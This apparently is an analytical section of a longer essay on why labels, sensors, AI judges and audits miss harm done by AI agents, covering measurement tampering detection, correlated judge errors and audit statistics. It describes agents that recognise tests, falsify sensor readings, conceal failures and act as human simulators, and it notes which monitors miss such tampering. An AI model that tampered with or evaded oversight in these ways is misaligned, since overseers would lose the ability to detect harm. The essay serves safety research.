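Volkswagen's engineers failed to design a diesel engine that would both meet US limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2017 press release, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. To conceal the excess emissions, they wrote software that recognised the published driving pattern of the official laboratory test. The car ran its emissions controls fully during the test but reduced them on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

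About 590,000 cars in the United States had such software. It defeated the official test in the same way every time, and drivers could not measure nitrogen oxides themselves, so having more cars on the road did not add independent chances of discovery. In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published on-road measurements that revealed the discrepancy between road and test emissions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen employees then spent more than 18 months giving regulators false explanations.

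The laboratory test missed Volkswagen's more severe violations as well as its milder ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports emissions of up to 40 times the limit for cars with 2.0-litre engines and up to nine times for those with 3.0-litre engines, yet both groups passed. Outside the laboratory, investigators identified the worse group first, and the agency announced violations by the 2.0-litre cars in September 2015 and by the 3.0-litre cars in November. Two groups are too few to establish a pattern, but the order fits the idea that large harms become easy to notice once someone measures them with a method that the concealment does not control.

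The harm was severe partly because it was missed. The first cars with the software were from the 2009 model year. Because they passed their emissions tests, Volkswagen could keep selling cars with the software up to the 2016 model year, and each one added to the pollution.

Volkswagen's software behaved like an AI agent that recognises a test and acts differently during it. Current models can recognise some tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. But Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote a rule to cheat, whereas an AI model could acquire such behaviour in training without anyone programming it. We also can't use the scandal to estimate how often tests miss grave harm, because it became famous for the large harm it caused. Few people would have investigated a car that exceeded the limit by 5%.

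### Waiting for the consequences

If harm goes unnoticed only because it appears late, labellers can wait for it. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, buyers could keep or return a product after learning the truth about it. The regret rate was 64% with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 23% with the one trained on hindsight ratings. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with how good the outcome was for the second chatbot, but not for the first.

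A language model played the shopper, chose a product, simulated the outcome, and then judged the chatbot knowing that outcome, so there was no need to wait for real consequences. When the judge received only immediate impressions, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the outcomes fell. Showing the judge part of the outcome made both rise, and showing all of it brought the two even closer together. Liang and colleagues found similar benefits in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

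They also argue that the simulation doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. Even if the outcome comes from the chatbot's own model of the world, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the shopper as long as what it tells the shopper doesn't affect the simulated outcome. Concealment breaks this condition, as in the SmartVault. Volkswagen's cars would have passed the same laboratory test no matter how long regulators waited.

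Waiting can therefore reduce the miss rate while the labels still miss most of the harm they missed before. In the example with 1,000 accidents and 100 concealed failures, suppose a longer wait halves the misses among accidents of each severity but reveals no concealed failures. The miss rate falls from 21.9% to 13.7%, but the share of harm missed falls only from 27.0% to 26.1%. The covariance becomes more positive because the labels miss fewer of the minor accidents.

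The shopping experiment cannot show whether labels miss serious harms more often than minor ones, because it scores every unsuitable purchase as equally bad.

### Measurements that are missing

No published study seems to have measured how the miss rate for harm by AI agents changes with the severity of the harm. There also seems to be no reliable estimate of the share of severe failures that agents conceal. That share determines the sign of the covariance in the example with accidents and concealed failures.

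Some studies collect part of the necessary information. Sheahan had AI judges score the severity of each problem from 0 to 7 and compared the scores with those of human experts. More capable judges scored severity more accurately and detected problems better overall, but Sheahan does not give a miss rate for each severity level. OpenAI reports the severity of the failures that its new safeguards missed, but not the severity of those they caught, or the number of failures in either group.

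A direct test would need cases known to be harmful from evidence other than the labels, with severity scored by people who do not know which cases the labels caught. To distinguish a 20% miss rate for minor harms from a 40% rate for severe ones by the usual statistical standards, the test would need about 80 cases of each.

No developer would let an agent cause 80 severe harms to take a measurement. Researchers can stage failures in a simulation instead, but if they set how well each failure is hidden, they also set the covariance. A more informative simulation would let the agent choose what to do and whether to hide it, and would record the outcome exactly, somewhere the agent could not access.

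## When a second sensor or judge misses the same cases

Adding a second observer, such as another camera or reviewer, may catch harm that the first one missed. How much this helps depends on both how many cases the second observer misses and which ones.

Let m₁ and m₂ be the two observers' miss rates. The share of harmful cases that both miss is

m₁m₂ + Cov(miss₁, miss₂),

where each "miss" equals 1 if that observer misses the case and 0 if not. If each observer misses 10% of harms and the misses are independent, the covariance is zero and both miss 1%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.7, the covariance is 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.063, and both miss 7.3%. The second observer then catches only about a quarter of what the first one missed, instead of nine tenths.

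These figures assume that the developer acts when either observer raises an alarm, which also causes more false alarms. A developer who waits for both alarms would miss 12.7% of harms at this correlation, more than with one observer alone.

Two observers' misses can be correlated even if the observers share no parts and never communicate, because some harms are hard for both to see. Suppose 8% of harms are well hidden, and each observer independently misses 95% of those but only 2.6% of the rest. Each then misses 10% overall, and both miss 7.3%. Because both tend to miss the hidden harms, their agreement that no harm occurred is weak evidence. More observers of the same sort add little. Ten of them would all miss 4.8% of harms, whereas ten observers with fully independent misses would all miss one in ten billion.

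If the hidden harms are also ten times as severe as the others, one observer misses 46% of the total harm and two together miss 42%. Adding the second observer cuts the miss rate by more than a quarter but the share of harm missed by less than a tenth.

### Learning from measurements that disagree

Roger and colleagues treated cases in which several measurements disagreed as examples of tampering and trained a detector on them, hoping it would also recognise tampering that had falsified every measurement.

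Their diamond programs come from templates for single actions. The 29 easy templates never lead to successful tampering, and the 76 hard ones can. The trusted set has 5,000 programs built only from easy templates, and the diamond survives in half of them. The untrusted set has 20,000 programs that use both kinds:

- In 40%, the diamond is there and all three measurements are good.
- In 10%, the diamond is gone but all three measurements are still good. These are the fakes.
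- In 35%, all three measurements are bad.
- In 15%, the measurements disagree.

A developer who required three good measurements would therefore be wrong about one in five of the untrusted programs that passed. The researchers chose these proportions, so they are not an estimate of how often three measurements fail together.

The researchers first train a language model to predict the measurements from the program's text. Like the SmartVault's predictor, this model may need to represent any tampering internally to predict well. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to separate the trusted programs from the untrusted ones with conflicting measurements. The probe's training data exclude all other programs, including every fake. Because the trusted set contains honest losses as well as honest successes, the probe cannot do well just by detecting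 that the diamond is gone.

Roger and colleagues test whether the probe can tell fakes from real successes when all the measurements are good. They score it by AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector ranks a random real success above a random fake. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Data set | Measurements | Fakes among untrusted cases with all measurements good | Result of the tampering probe |
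|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Shine, hardness and printed description | 20% | AUROC of 0.93 |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | GPT-4's forecasts of what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by telephone and in the transactions | 45% | Best method tried, but far from perfect |
| Text properties | Three traits of a rewritten text, such as a reference to a film | 9% | Better than simple baselines, but well below the ceiling |
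| Short programs | Results of 5 to 10 tests | 11% | Worse than simple baselines |

The ceiling is a probe trained on the true labels, which a developer would not have. For the diamonds, Roger and colleagues write in their detailed results that no technique comes close to this ceiling, but in their summary and discussion they write that the best techniques nearly match it. Since no AUROC can exceed 1, the tampering probe is at most 0.07 below the ceiling. In the discussion, they also describe the results for the stories as a near match, but in the detailed results the ceiling for the stories is almost perfect and no technique approaches it.

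A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 can still reject many real successes. Roger and colleagues set a threshold meant to let through 5% of the diamond fakes, and it let through 3.8%. If the scores of fakes and real successes both followed normal distributions with the same spread, that threshold would also reject more than a third of the real successes.

It is also unclear how much the detector relied on the model's understanding of the programs. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the results hardly changed. They take this as a hint that the models were mostly finding patterns unrelated to their knowledge of code.

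The method did worst where disagreement is a poor sign of tampering. In the short programs, 45% of the untrusted cases pass some tests and fail others, usually because the function has an ordinary mistake. In the text task, a model must judge whether a text meets a condition, and the measurements check for changes that the condition should trigger. Other conditions can trigger similar changes, and the measurements can conflict by chance. Roger and colleagues are unsure whether these failures come from a weakness in the method or from unrealistic data.

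More worryingly, the probe stopped working when the researchers added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's measurements would conflict and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. Apparently, it had learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence, not whether there was tampering. Such a probe misses exactly the cases in which the tampering succeeds, much as a human simulator would. Some versions recovered to between 0.90 and 0.95 when the researchers trained a whole model from scratch to predict evidence of tampering, instead of adding a probe to the model that predicted the measurements. This variant of the stories is unrealistic because plans rarely include a statement of whether they will leave evidence, but a capable model might well infer this itself.

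### What botched tampering leaves behind

The method relies on failed tampering attempts, which leave conflicting measurements, whereas an agent that honestly tries the task and fails usually leaves measurements that all show the failure. Conflicting measurements can therefore be used to label tampering that nobody understood in advance. Tampering that fully succeeds provides no such examples, so the detector must generalise to it from the failed attempts.

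A more skilled agent will leave fewer partly successful attempts at tampering for a detector to learn from. Suppose each attempt must falsify three measurements, with the same independent chance of success on each. If that chance is 50%, there are six partial successes for every complete one, but at 95% the ratio is reversed. Training can have the same effect without making the agent more skilled, because it penalises plans that leave suspicious readings. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or that developers could train a copy of the model to tamper in a safe environment. Their experiments used fixed data, so no agent was trying to evade the detector.

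Some tampering might have no botched version. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the SmartVault scenario, gives an extreme example in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"). An AI first installs a device that cuts the power to the AI's motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a preset code. If even one action differs, the device stops the AI and no tampering occurs, so no near-identical plan leaves visible signs. ARC presents this only as a possible failure and does not estimate its likelihood.

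If an outsider such as a thief tries to hack the cameras and the AI stops him, the attempt may leave the same traces as failed tampering by the AI. A detector trained on those traces could penalise an AI for protecting its sensors.

Roger and colleagues describe a second way to recognise a fake, based on why the measurements agree. When the diamond is really there, all three are good for the same reason as in the trusted set. When it is gone, something else must make them agree. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* has the related aim of distinguishing a model's prediction that the diamond will remain from its prediction that someone will tamper with the cameras. Roger and colleagues designed one of their techniques, exclusion fine-tuning, around their idea, and it scored 0.89 on the diamonds. But a simpler version without the part that was supposed to matter scored 0.90, so the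 result does little to support the explanation.

All of this requires several robust measurements of the same outcome. One published objection is that nobody can build them for most of the important tasks that developers want advanced AI to do. A power plant's output can be metered in several places, but three sound measurements of whether a research plan is promising are hard to think of. Roger and colleagues accept that some outcomes may be hard or expensive to measure more than once, but they expect concrete, short-term measurements to suffice for many tasks. Their *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that detecting tampering is more likely to work than solving the general problem of training strong models on labels from weaker ones, although a general solution would be worth more.

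Later work suggests that conflicting measurements may not be necessary. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues report competitive results on the tampering benchmark without using any measurements from the untrusted set. Their method trains several classifiers that all fit the trusted labels, then trains them to disagree more confidently on the unlabelled cases where they already differ most. Ideally, one classifier ends up tracking whether the diamond is there and another whether it appears to be there. A developer can use a few true labels from the harder cases to choose between the classifiers, or treat any disagreement as a reason for caution.

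The method has to assume a minimum rate at which the two ideas disagree. On six other data sets, a version that assumed at least 50% did poorly when the true rate was lower. A version that assumed 10% did best when the true rate was 10%, the lowest rate Daniels and colleagues tested in this comparison. Tampering in a deployed system could be far rarer than that.

### Sensors kept in reserve

Developers could also keep some sensors in reserve, outside the AI's training. In one proposal, the predictor forecasts only the ordinary sensors, but people also see the reserve sensors before they answer the questions that train the reporter. Those people would sometimes notice tampering that the ordinary sensors missed.

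ARC objects that the reporter could become a better human simulator by also predicting the reserve readings and answering as a person who had seen all the readings would. This might take little extra computation, because the AI could notice the reserve sensors or infer their positions from what the developers had done before. It would not need to be sure that a sensor existed. The labels would contain fewer errors, but the reporter would still be a human simulator.

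ARC considers extending the idea by training a model to predict what any sensor would show from a description of it, then asking about sensors that nobody has installed. But the training data would describe only real sensors, so a well-informed model might treat the description of a non-existent one as a sign that something was odd, and its answer would then reveal little about the diamond. The model might also correctly predict that the AI would have found such a sensor and tampered with it.

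The developer could instead ask another AI for an experiment that would expose any tampering, but that AI might propose one that tampers with an untouched room to create suspicious evidence. One defence is to count a room as suspicious only if a short experiment exposes a problem. In ARC's example of how this can fail, an AI that has spent 10N + 100 steps tampering needs N steps to undo its work. Exposing the tampering therefore takes 10 steps after 200 steps of tampering, and 200 steps after 2,100. Tampering from scratch takes only about a hundred steps, so a limit short enough to rule it out would also make the most heavily altered rooms look safe.

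*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* argues for using reserve sensors only to check the chosen plan, not to train a reporter. The predictor forecasts the readings of all the sensors, but the planner uses only the forecasts for the ordinary ones when it searches for plans. A conflict between the two sets of forecasts then indicates tampering. Fooling the reserve sensors gives the planner no advantage, so it will not do so if that takes any extra effort. A developer gets the same protection by not using a label to select plans.

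The protection weakens if the developer responds to an alarm by searching again. Of the SmartVault's 200 plans that look safe, 100 protect the diamond and 100 fake the picture. Suppose 20 of the fakes also fool the reserve sensors. If the developer checks the first plan that looks safe and ends the project when the sensors conflict, the chance of carrying out a fake is 20 in 200, or 10%. If the developer discards each plan that fails the check and tries another, the chance is 20 in 120, or 17%. A planner that learned from the rejections could raise the chance much further, because it could learn which fakes pass.

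For this reason, one commenter on the proposal argues that a developer can use such a check only once. Another replies that its value declines gradually. In an invented example, a training method is equally likely to be good or bad. A good method produces an honest planner 90% of the time, one that the check catches 8% of the time, and one that tampers and passes 2% of the time. For a bad method, the figures are 10%, 72% and 18%. A planner that passes on the first attempt has an 83% chance of being honest. Each failure makes it more likely that the method is bad, so a planner that passes after one failure has a 52% chance of being honest, and one that passes after three failures has a 36% chance.

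A plan can also fool the reserve sensors by accident. A screen placed far from both cameras deceives both, even if the planner needed to deceive only one. Adding ordinary cameras can make this worse, because the easiest way to fool many cameras may be a counterfeit diamond, which would also fool any reserve camera. A reserve sensor is therefore most useful if it records a different kind of evidence, such as the diamond's weight.

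An outside thief, unlike the planner, may want to fool every sensor. The proposal is to catch him by looking for details he does not know, such as a tiny flaw in the diamond that his fake picture would lack. This fails if the thief can examine the real diamond or film it for the fake picture.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Adding another AI judge is much easier than adding another physical sensor, and a developer can choose judges from different companies in the hope that their errors will differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much such models' errors differ by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

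Among 71 models on a benchmark called Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

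This measure does not carry over directly to verdicts of "harmful" or "safe". With only two options, two judges who are both wrong always agree, so what matters is how often they are wrong about the same cases. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that covers both situations. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that two models give to each answer and add up the products, which gives the chance that the models would pick the same answer. They average this over all questions and compare it with what they would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy:

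similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A similarity of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. If two observers each miss 10% of harms and both miss 7.3%, they agree on 94.6% of harmful cases, compared with the 82% expected if their misses were independent. Their similarity is therefore (0.946 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.7, the same as the correlation between their misses.

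Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's similarity to models from other developers in its group. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions than on easy ones, which suggests that the trend doesn't arise only because strong models fail mainly on the hardest questions.

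Two judges can miss less harm together even as their errors become more similar, because each judge may also improve. If two judges each miss 20% of harms and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both miss the same 10.4% of harms. If each improves to 10% while the correlation rises to 0.7, that figure falls to 7.3%. However, the second judge now catches only 27% of the harms the first one misses, compared with 48% before. A developer who assumed the errors were independent would expect the better pair to miss 1% of harms, which is too low by a factor of 7.3, compared with a factor of 2.6 for the original pair.

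Judges also tend to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers, and found an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble good judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

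Kim and colleagues found that when a judge's own answers are used as the answer key, it overrates models weaker than itself and underrates stronger ones. This pattern is compatible with a miss rate that rises or falls with capability, because a score combines missed errors with false alarms. It therefore doesn't contradict the idea that labels fail more on capable agents. Suppose a weak model gets 50 of 100 answers wrong and the judge accepts 10 of those, while a strong model gets 10 wrong and the judge accepts 5. The judge adds more undeserved points to the weak model's score, but it misses 20% of the weak model's errors and 50% of the strong model's.

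Both studies are good evidence that choosing judges from different companies does not make their errors independent. They are weaker evidence about how often today's judges overlook the same harmful action, because they rely mainly on multiple-choice questions and on models now well over a year old.

### Juries of judges

A developer can also ask several judges the same question and take the majority verdict. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by sampling one model several times, with some randomness in its answers. On LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges, the correlation between jurors' errors was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models.

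The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% in a jury of three and 48.2% in a jury of five. These results are a poor illustration of how much accuracy a jury loses to correlated errors, because the single judge did worse than a coin toss. Majority voting amplifies whichever verdict is more common, so five independent jurors with the same accuracy would have been right only 43% of the time.

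The loss from correlated errors is clearer when each judge is good. Yang and colleagues model correlated jurors by drawing each case's chance of a correct verdict from a beta distribution, whose spread depends on the correlation. Under this model, five jurors who are each right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.7, reach the right majority verdict 80.7% of the time, compared with 94.2% if they were independent. In experiments on LLMBar, the model's median error in predicting a jury's accuracy was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for a prediction that assumed independence.

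Someone guarding against severe harm would probably act on a single alarm instead of a majority, so a harm goes undetected only if every judge misses it. Under the same model, if five judges each miss 10% of harmful cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, all five miss the same 5%. If their errors were independent, all five would miss one harmful case in 100,000.

Correlated errors are easy to find in repeated samples from one model. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, but Yang and colleagues do not say how correlated those errors were. All the models in these juries received the same instructions, which may be one source of shared errors.

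Debate between judges changed the verdicts more than voting did. Qwen3-4B scored 61.7% alone and 89.7% in a debate with the stronger GLM-5.1. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% on its own, so using GLM-5.1 alone would have worked as well. The software also replaced unreadable verdicts with a default or the judge's previous verdict, and didn't record how often it did so. Some of the change may therefore not come from the debate.

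### Estimating the harms that neither observer caught

Two observers can also help a developer estimate how many harms both have missed. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. If one observer lists n₁ harms, the other lists n₂, and b harms are on both lists, the standard estimate of the total is

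n₁n₂/b.

If the second observer found half of the harms on the first list, it probably found half of all harms. This inference works if being on one list doesn't change a harm's chance of being on the other.

Suppose there are 100 harms, 50 visible and 50 hidden. Two observers work independently, and each catches any given visible harm with a probability of 0.8 and any given hidden one with a probability of 0.05. On average, each observer lists 40 + 2.5 = 42.5 harms, and 32 + 0.125 = 32.125 are on both lists. The estimated total is 42.5²/32.125, or about 56. Together the observers caught about 53 harms, so the developer would conclude that they had missed about 3, when they had actually missed about 47.

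The size of the error follows from the covariance between the observers' chances of catching each harm, s₁ and s₂. With large numbers, the estimate approaches the true total divided by

1 + Cov(s₁, s₂)/(E[s₁]E[s₂]).

In the example, the covariance is 0.141 and the average chance is 0.425 for each observer, so the divisor is 1.78. The estimate is too low whenever the covariance is positive. A developer who is confident that the covariance is positive can still use the estimate as a minimum.

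The error is larger for total harm than for the number of harms if the hidden cases are more severe. If each hidden harm is ten times as severe as a visible one, the two lists contain 53% of the harms but only 18% of the total harm.

Observers with different blind spots produce the opposite error, an overestimate. Suppose one observer catches 80% of the first 50 harms and 5% of the other 50, and a second observer does the reverse. Together they catch 81 harms, compared with 53 for a pair with the same blind spots. But only 4 harms are on both lists on average, so the estimated total rises to about 452. The pair that finds the most harms can therefore give a poor estimate of how many there are.

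In principle, the developer could correct for the difference by estimating visible and hidden harms separately. In the first example, using average counts, this gives 50 harms in each group. But on average only 0.125 hidden harms appear on both lists, so about 88% of the time there would be none, and the formula would divide by zero. The developer would also need to recognise which listed harms were of the hidden kind.

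A third observer lets the developer test whether the first two lists depend on each other, but only among the harms the third observer caught. If the hidden harms had no chance of appearing on any list, the lists would look the same, and the two-list estimate in the example would be 40 × 40/32 = 50, whether there were 50 hidden harms or 5,000. To learn anything about them, the developer would have to examine cases no observer had flagged, for instance by auditing a random sample with evidence the observers did not have.

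## Estimating missed harm from an audit sample

An audit sample is a set of cases labeled safe that someone re-examines more carefully. If N cases are labeled safe and re-examining n of them finds k harmful ones, the basic estimate of the number of missed harms is N × k/n. To estimate the total severity of the missed harm, the developer adds up the severities of those k cases and multiplies by N/n.

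This multiplication assumes that the developer chose the cases at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out what an audit establishes without that assumption. If reviewers examine 1,000 of 99,018 cases and find no harm, the other 98,018 could all be safe or all be harmful. If the sample is random, reviewers are very unlikely to find no harm when much of the pool is harmful. A developer who picks suspicious-looking cases may find more harm, but cannot scale up the result, because those cases do not represent the rest.

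The estimate also assumes that the sample is large enough and that the second look finds the truth. Both are in doubt in practice. OpenAI, for example, audits some of its own agents' activity in this way. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, cheap classifiers screen the activity first, and a random 5% of what passes goes on to a further review. That reviewer is itself an AI model. (Some of the most closely watched activity skips the classifiers and goes straight to the reviewer.)

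### How many cases are enough

In the earlier example, 99,018 of the 100,000 episodes were labeled safe. These include ten minor harms and eight severe ones, totaling 8,010 units of missed harm. We assume for now that the second look is always correct.

A random audit of 1,000 cases has about a 1% chance of including any particular missed harm. About 83% of the time, it includes none of the 18, and the estimate of missed harm is zero. About 9% of the time, it includes only minor misses, and the estimate is 99 units for each one included. In the remaining 8%, it includes at least one of the eight severe misses, and the estimate is at least 99,018 units, more than 12 times the true total of 8,010. The average estimate over all possible audits is exactly the true total, but no single audit of this size can produce an estimate close to it.

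The developer would have to audit about 31% of the cases, or roughly 30,900, to have a 95% chance of including at least one severe miss. A 5% sample would have about a one-in-three chance of including one.

An audit that finds no harmful cases still sets an upper limit on their share. If a share p of the cases is harmful, the chance that n random cases include none is about (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to doctors who read that an operation has had no complications. If 1,000 audited cases include no harmful ones, the limit is 0.3%, or about 297 of the 99,018. *RealCompanion* (2026) applies the rule to a benchmark built from real conversations. A manual check of 119 items that an AI auditor had not flagged found no faulty reference answers,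 which gives a limit of about 2.5%.

*RealCompanion* calls this figure a miss rate, but it is a limit on the share of unflagged items that are faulty. The share of all harmful cases that the labels missed can be much higher. In the example, the labels caught 982 harms, so if they missed 297, they missed 23% of the 1,279 total.

A limit on the number of misses limits the total harm only if severity has a known maximum. If no case can exceed 1,000 units, 297 misses could add up to 297,000 units, which is 37 times the true figure. Without a maximum, even a clean audit puts no upper limit on the harm.

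Developers may also watch the results come in and stop when they look decisive, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, each running for up to 3,000 episodes, and recomputed a 95% interval after every episode. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

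### A second look that also misses

Suppose the second look catches 90% of the minor misses but only 10% of the severe ones, perhaps because reviewers read a log the agent has altered. Even if they examined all 99,018 cases, they would find on average nine minor misses and 0.8 severe ones, which amounts to 809 of the 8,010 units. About 43% of the time, they would find no severe misses and report roughly nine units.

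A larger sample brings the estimate closer to 809, not to 8,010. Likewise, the random tax audits would not have uncovered the foreign accounts by examining more taxpayers in the same way.

Correcting the 809 units for what the second look misses requires dividing by its harm-weighted sensitivity, the share of the missed harm that it would find if it covered every case. Here that is 809/8,010, or about 10%. Dividing by the share of cases it finds would help only a little. The second look finds 9.8 of the 18 missed harms on average, or 54%, and dividing 809 by 54% gives about 1,490 units, less than a fifth of the true 8,010.

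A thorough review of a few cases can therefore be more useful than a superficial review of many. If reviewers always found the truth but examined only a random tenth of the cases, they would also find 0.8 severe misses on average, but the developer would know to multiply by ten. In the superficial review, the reviewers find only a tenth of the severe misses in the cases they examine, and the developer can't correct for this because nobody has measured that fraction. A more thorough review usually needs different evidence, such as bank records instead of the agent's log.

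Medical researchers have a similar rule for reports that a drug caused "no serious adverse effects". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they checked for adverse effects.

A review of every action an agent took can still miss unsafe runs. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a language model that inspected every action flagged 81.5% of 81 unsafe runs and 11.8% of 68 safe ones. An audit that relied on this model would miss the other unsafe runs even if it covered every case.

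### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows how often the second look errs, a standard correction from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, can in principle recover the true number of harms. Let p be the true share of harmful cases, s the sensitivity of the second look, and a its false-alarm rate. It flags a share q of the cases, made up of true and false alarms:

q = sp + a(1 − p).

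Solving for p gives

p = (q − a)/(s − a).

The formula fails if s equals a, as it would for the jammed anemometer.

Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid test for HIV. An earlier study had measured the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its false-alarm rate at 3.1%. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of this uncertainty arises because the earlier study measured the false-alarm rate on only 32 uninfected people.

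False alarms cause even more trouble when harm is as rare as in the audit example. Suppose an AI judge gives all 99,018 cases a second look, with a sensitivity of 54% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags about 10 real harms and 990 safe cases. If the developer assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, the formula gives about 203 missed harms instead of 18. If the developer assumes 1.1%, it gives about −168. The developer can tell from a negative answer that the assumed error rates are wrong, but 203 looks plausible.

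The developer can remove most false alarms by having people read the flagged cases. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a guide for researchers who use AI labels in statistical studies, points out that the flagged group is small, so reading a sample of it shows how many flags are wrong. Misses are harder to find because they are scattered through the much larger unflagged group.

The correction also requires that the error rates apply to the cases under study. Ameur and colleagues prove how far off it will be otherwise, in what they call a transport bias theorem. They state it for success rates, but the algebra is the same for harm. Let s₀ and a₀ be the judge's error rates on the cases used to measure them, and let s and a be its rates on a new agent's cases. With enough data, the corrected estimate differs from the new agent's true harm rate p by

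[p(s − s₀) + (1 − p)(a − a₀)]/(s₀ − a₀).

The result follows from putting the new agent's q into the formula with the old error rates, then subtracting p. In the day-and-night example, s₀ is 80%, s is 50%, and there are no false alarms. If the night-time agent does harm in 3% of its episodes, the bias is 0.03 × (−0.3)/0.8, or about −1.1 percentage points, and its corrected harm rate is 1.9%. The daytime agent's corrected rate is 2%, its true rate, so the correction still puts the two agents in the wrong order. In general, the order is wrong when the difference between two agents' biases favours the worse agent by more than the true gap between their harm rates.

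When harm is rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so false alarms matter most. If the new agent's records trigger one percentage point more false alarms, the estimated harm rate rises by at least one point, which could be many times the true rate.

Taking a majority vote among repeated verdicts from the same judge does not reliably reduce bias. Voting makes the judge's more common verdict on each record even more likely, whether that verdict is right or wrong, so the bias can grow or shrink.

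*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two AI judges to look for wrong labels in image collections. Together, the judges found about two thirds of the wrong labels in one part of ImageNet-Hard, but almost none in ImageNet-A. After the researchers corrected the judges' count for that part of ImageNet-Hard, the estimated share of wrong labels ranged from 42% to 87%, depending on which image set supplied the error rates, compared with 41% from direct human labelling.

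In Ameur and colleagues' simulation with four agents, correcting the success rates with a single pair of error rates left them off by 16.8 percentage points on average. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time.

### Weighted random audits

Ameur and colleagues' remedy is to have people check a random sample of the new agent's own cases and to use the automatic judge only for a first guess. The developer decides in advance on a probability φ of auditing each case, which may differ between cases but must never be zero. For every case, a model predicts the outcome from the judge's verdict and features of the record. If reviewers audit the case, the developer adds a correction to the prediction:

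prediction + (human verdict − prediction)/φ.

An unaudited case contributes only its prediction. The estimate is the average of these contributions, or their sum if the developer wants a total. (Statisticians call the method augmented inverse-probability weighting.)

Consider a case with 1,000 units of harm, a predicted harm of 400, and a 10% chance of an audit. It contributes 400 to the estimate if it isn't audited and 400 + 600/0.1, or 6,400, if it is. The average is 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 6,400, which is 1,000. If the prediction were zero, the case would contribute 0 or 10,000, and the average would still be 1,000. Whatever the prediction, its error cancels on average because the correction is divided by φ, the chance of an audit. A better prediction only makes the estimate less variable.

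The cancellation holds only if reviewers see a random sample of cases, drawn with the stated probabilities, and the prediction for each case does not use that case's own human verdict. The agent must also be unable to tell which cases reviewers will examine. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models are getting better at spotting artificial settings, so the safest approach is to draw the sample after the episodes have ended.

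In the four-agent simulation, weighted audits kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points, and their intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time. In the harder simulation with 48 types of record, an audit of 12% of the cases gave an average error of 1.8 to 2.0 points. Correcting each type of record with its own error rates gave an average error of 18.8 points with 600 expert labels and 7.7 points with 4,800. Ameur and colleagues say the method still needs to be tested on real agents with live judges.

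The guarantee covers the automatic judge's mistakes but not the reviewers'. Suppose reviewers recognise the 1,000-unit harm only 10% of the time and otherwise record zero. Their verdicts then average 100 units, and so does the case's contribution to the estimate. Across the whole example, the weighted audit gives an unbiased estimate of 809 units, the total the same reviewers would have reported on average if they had examined every case.

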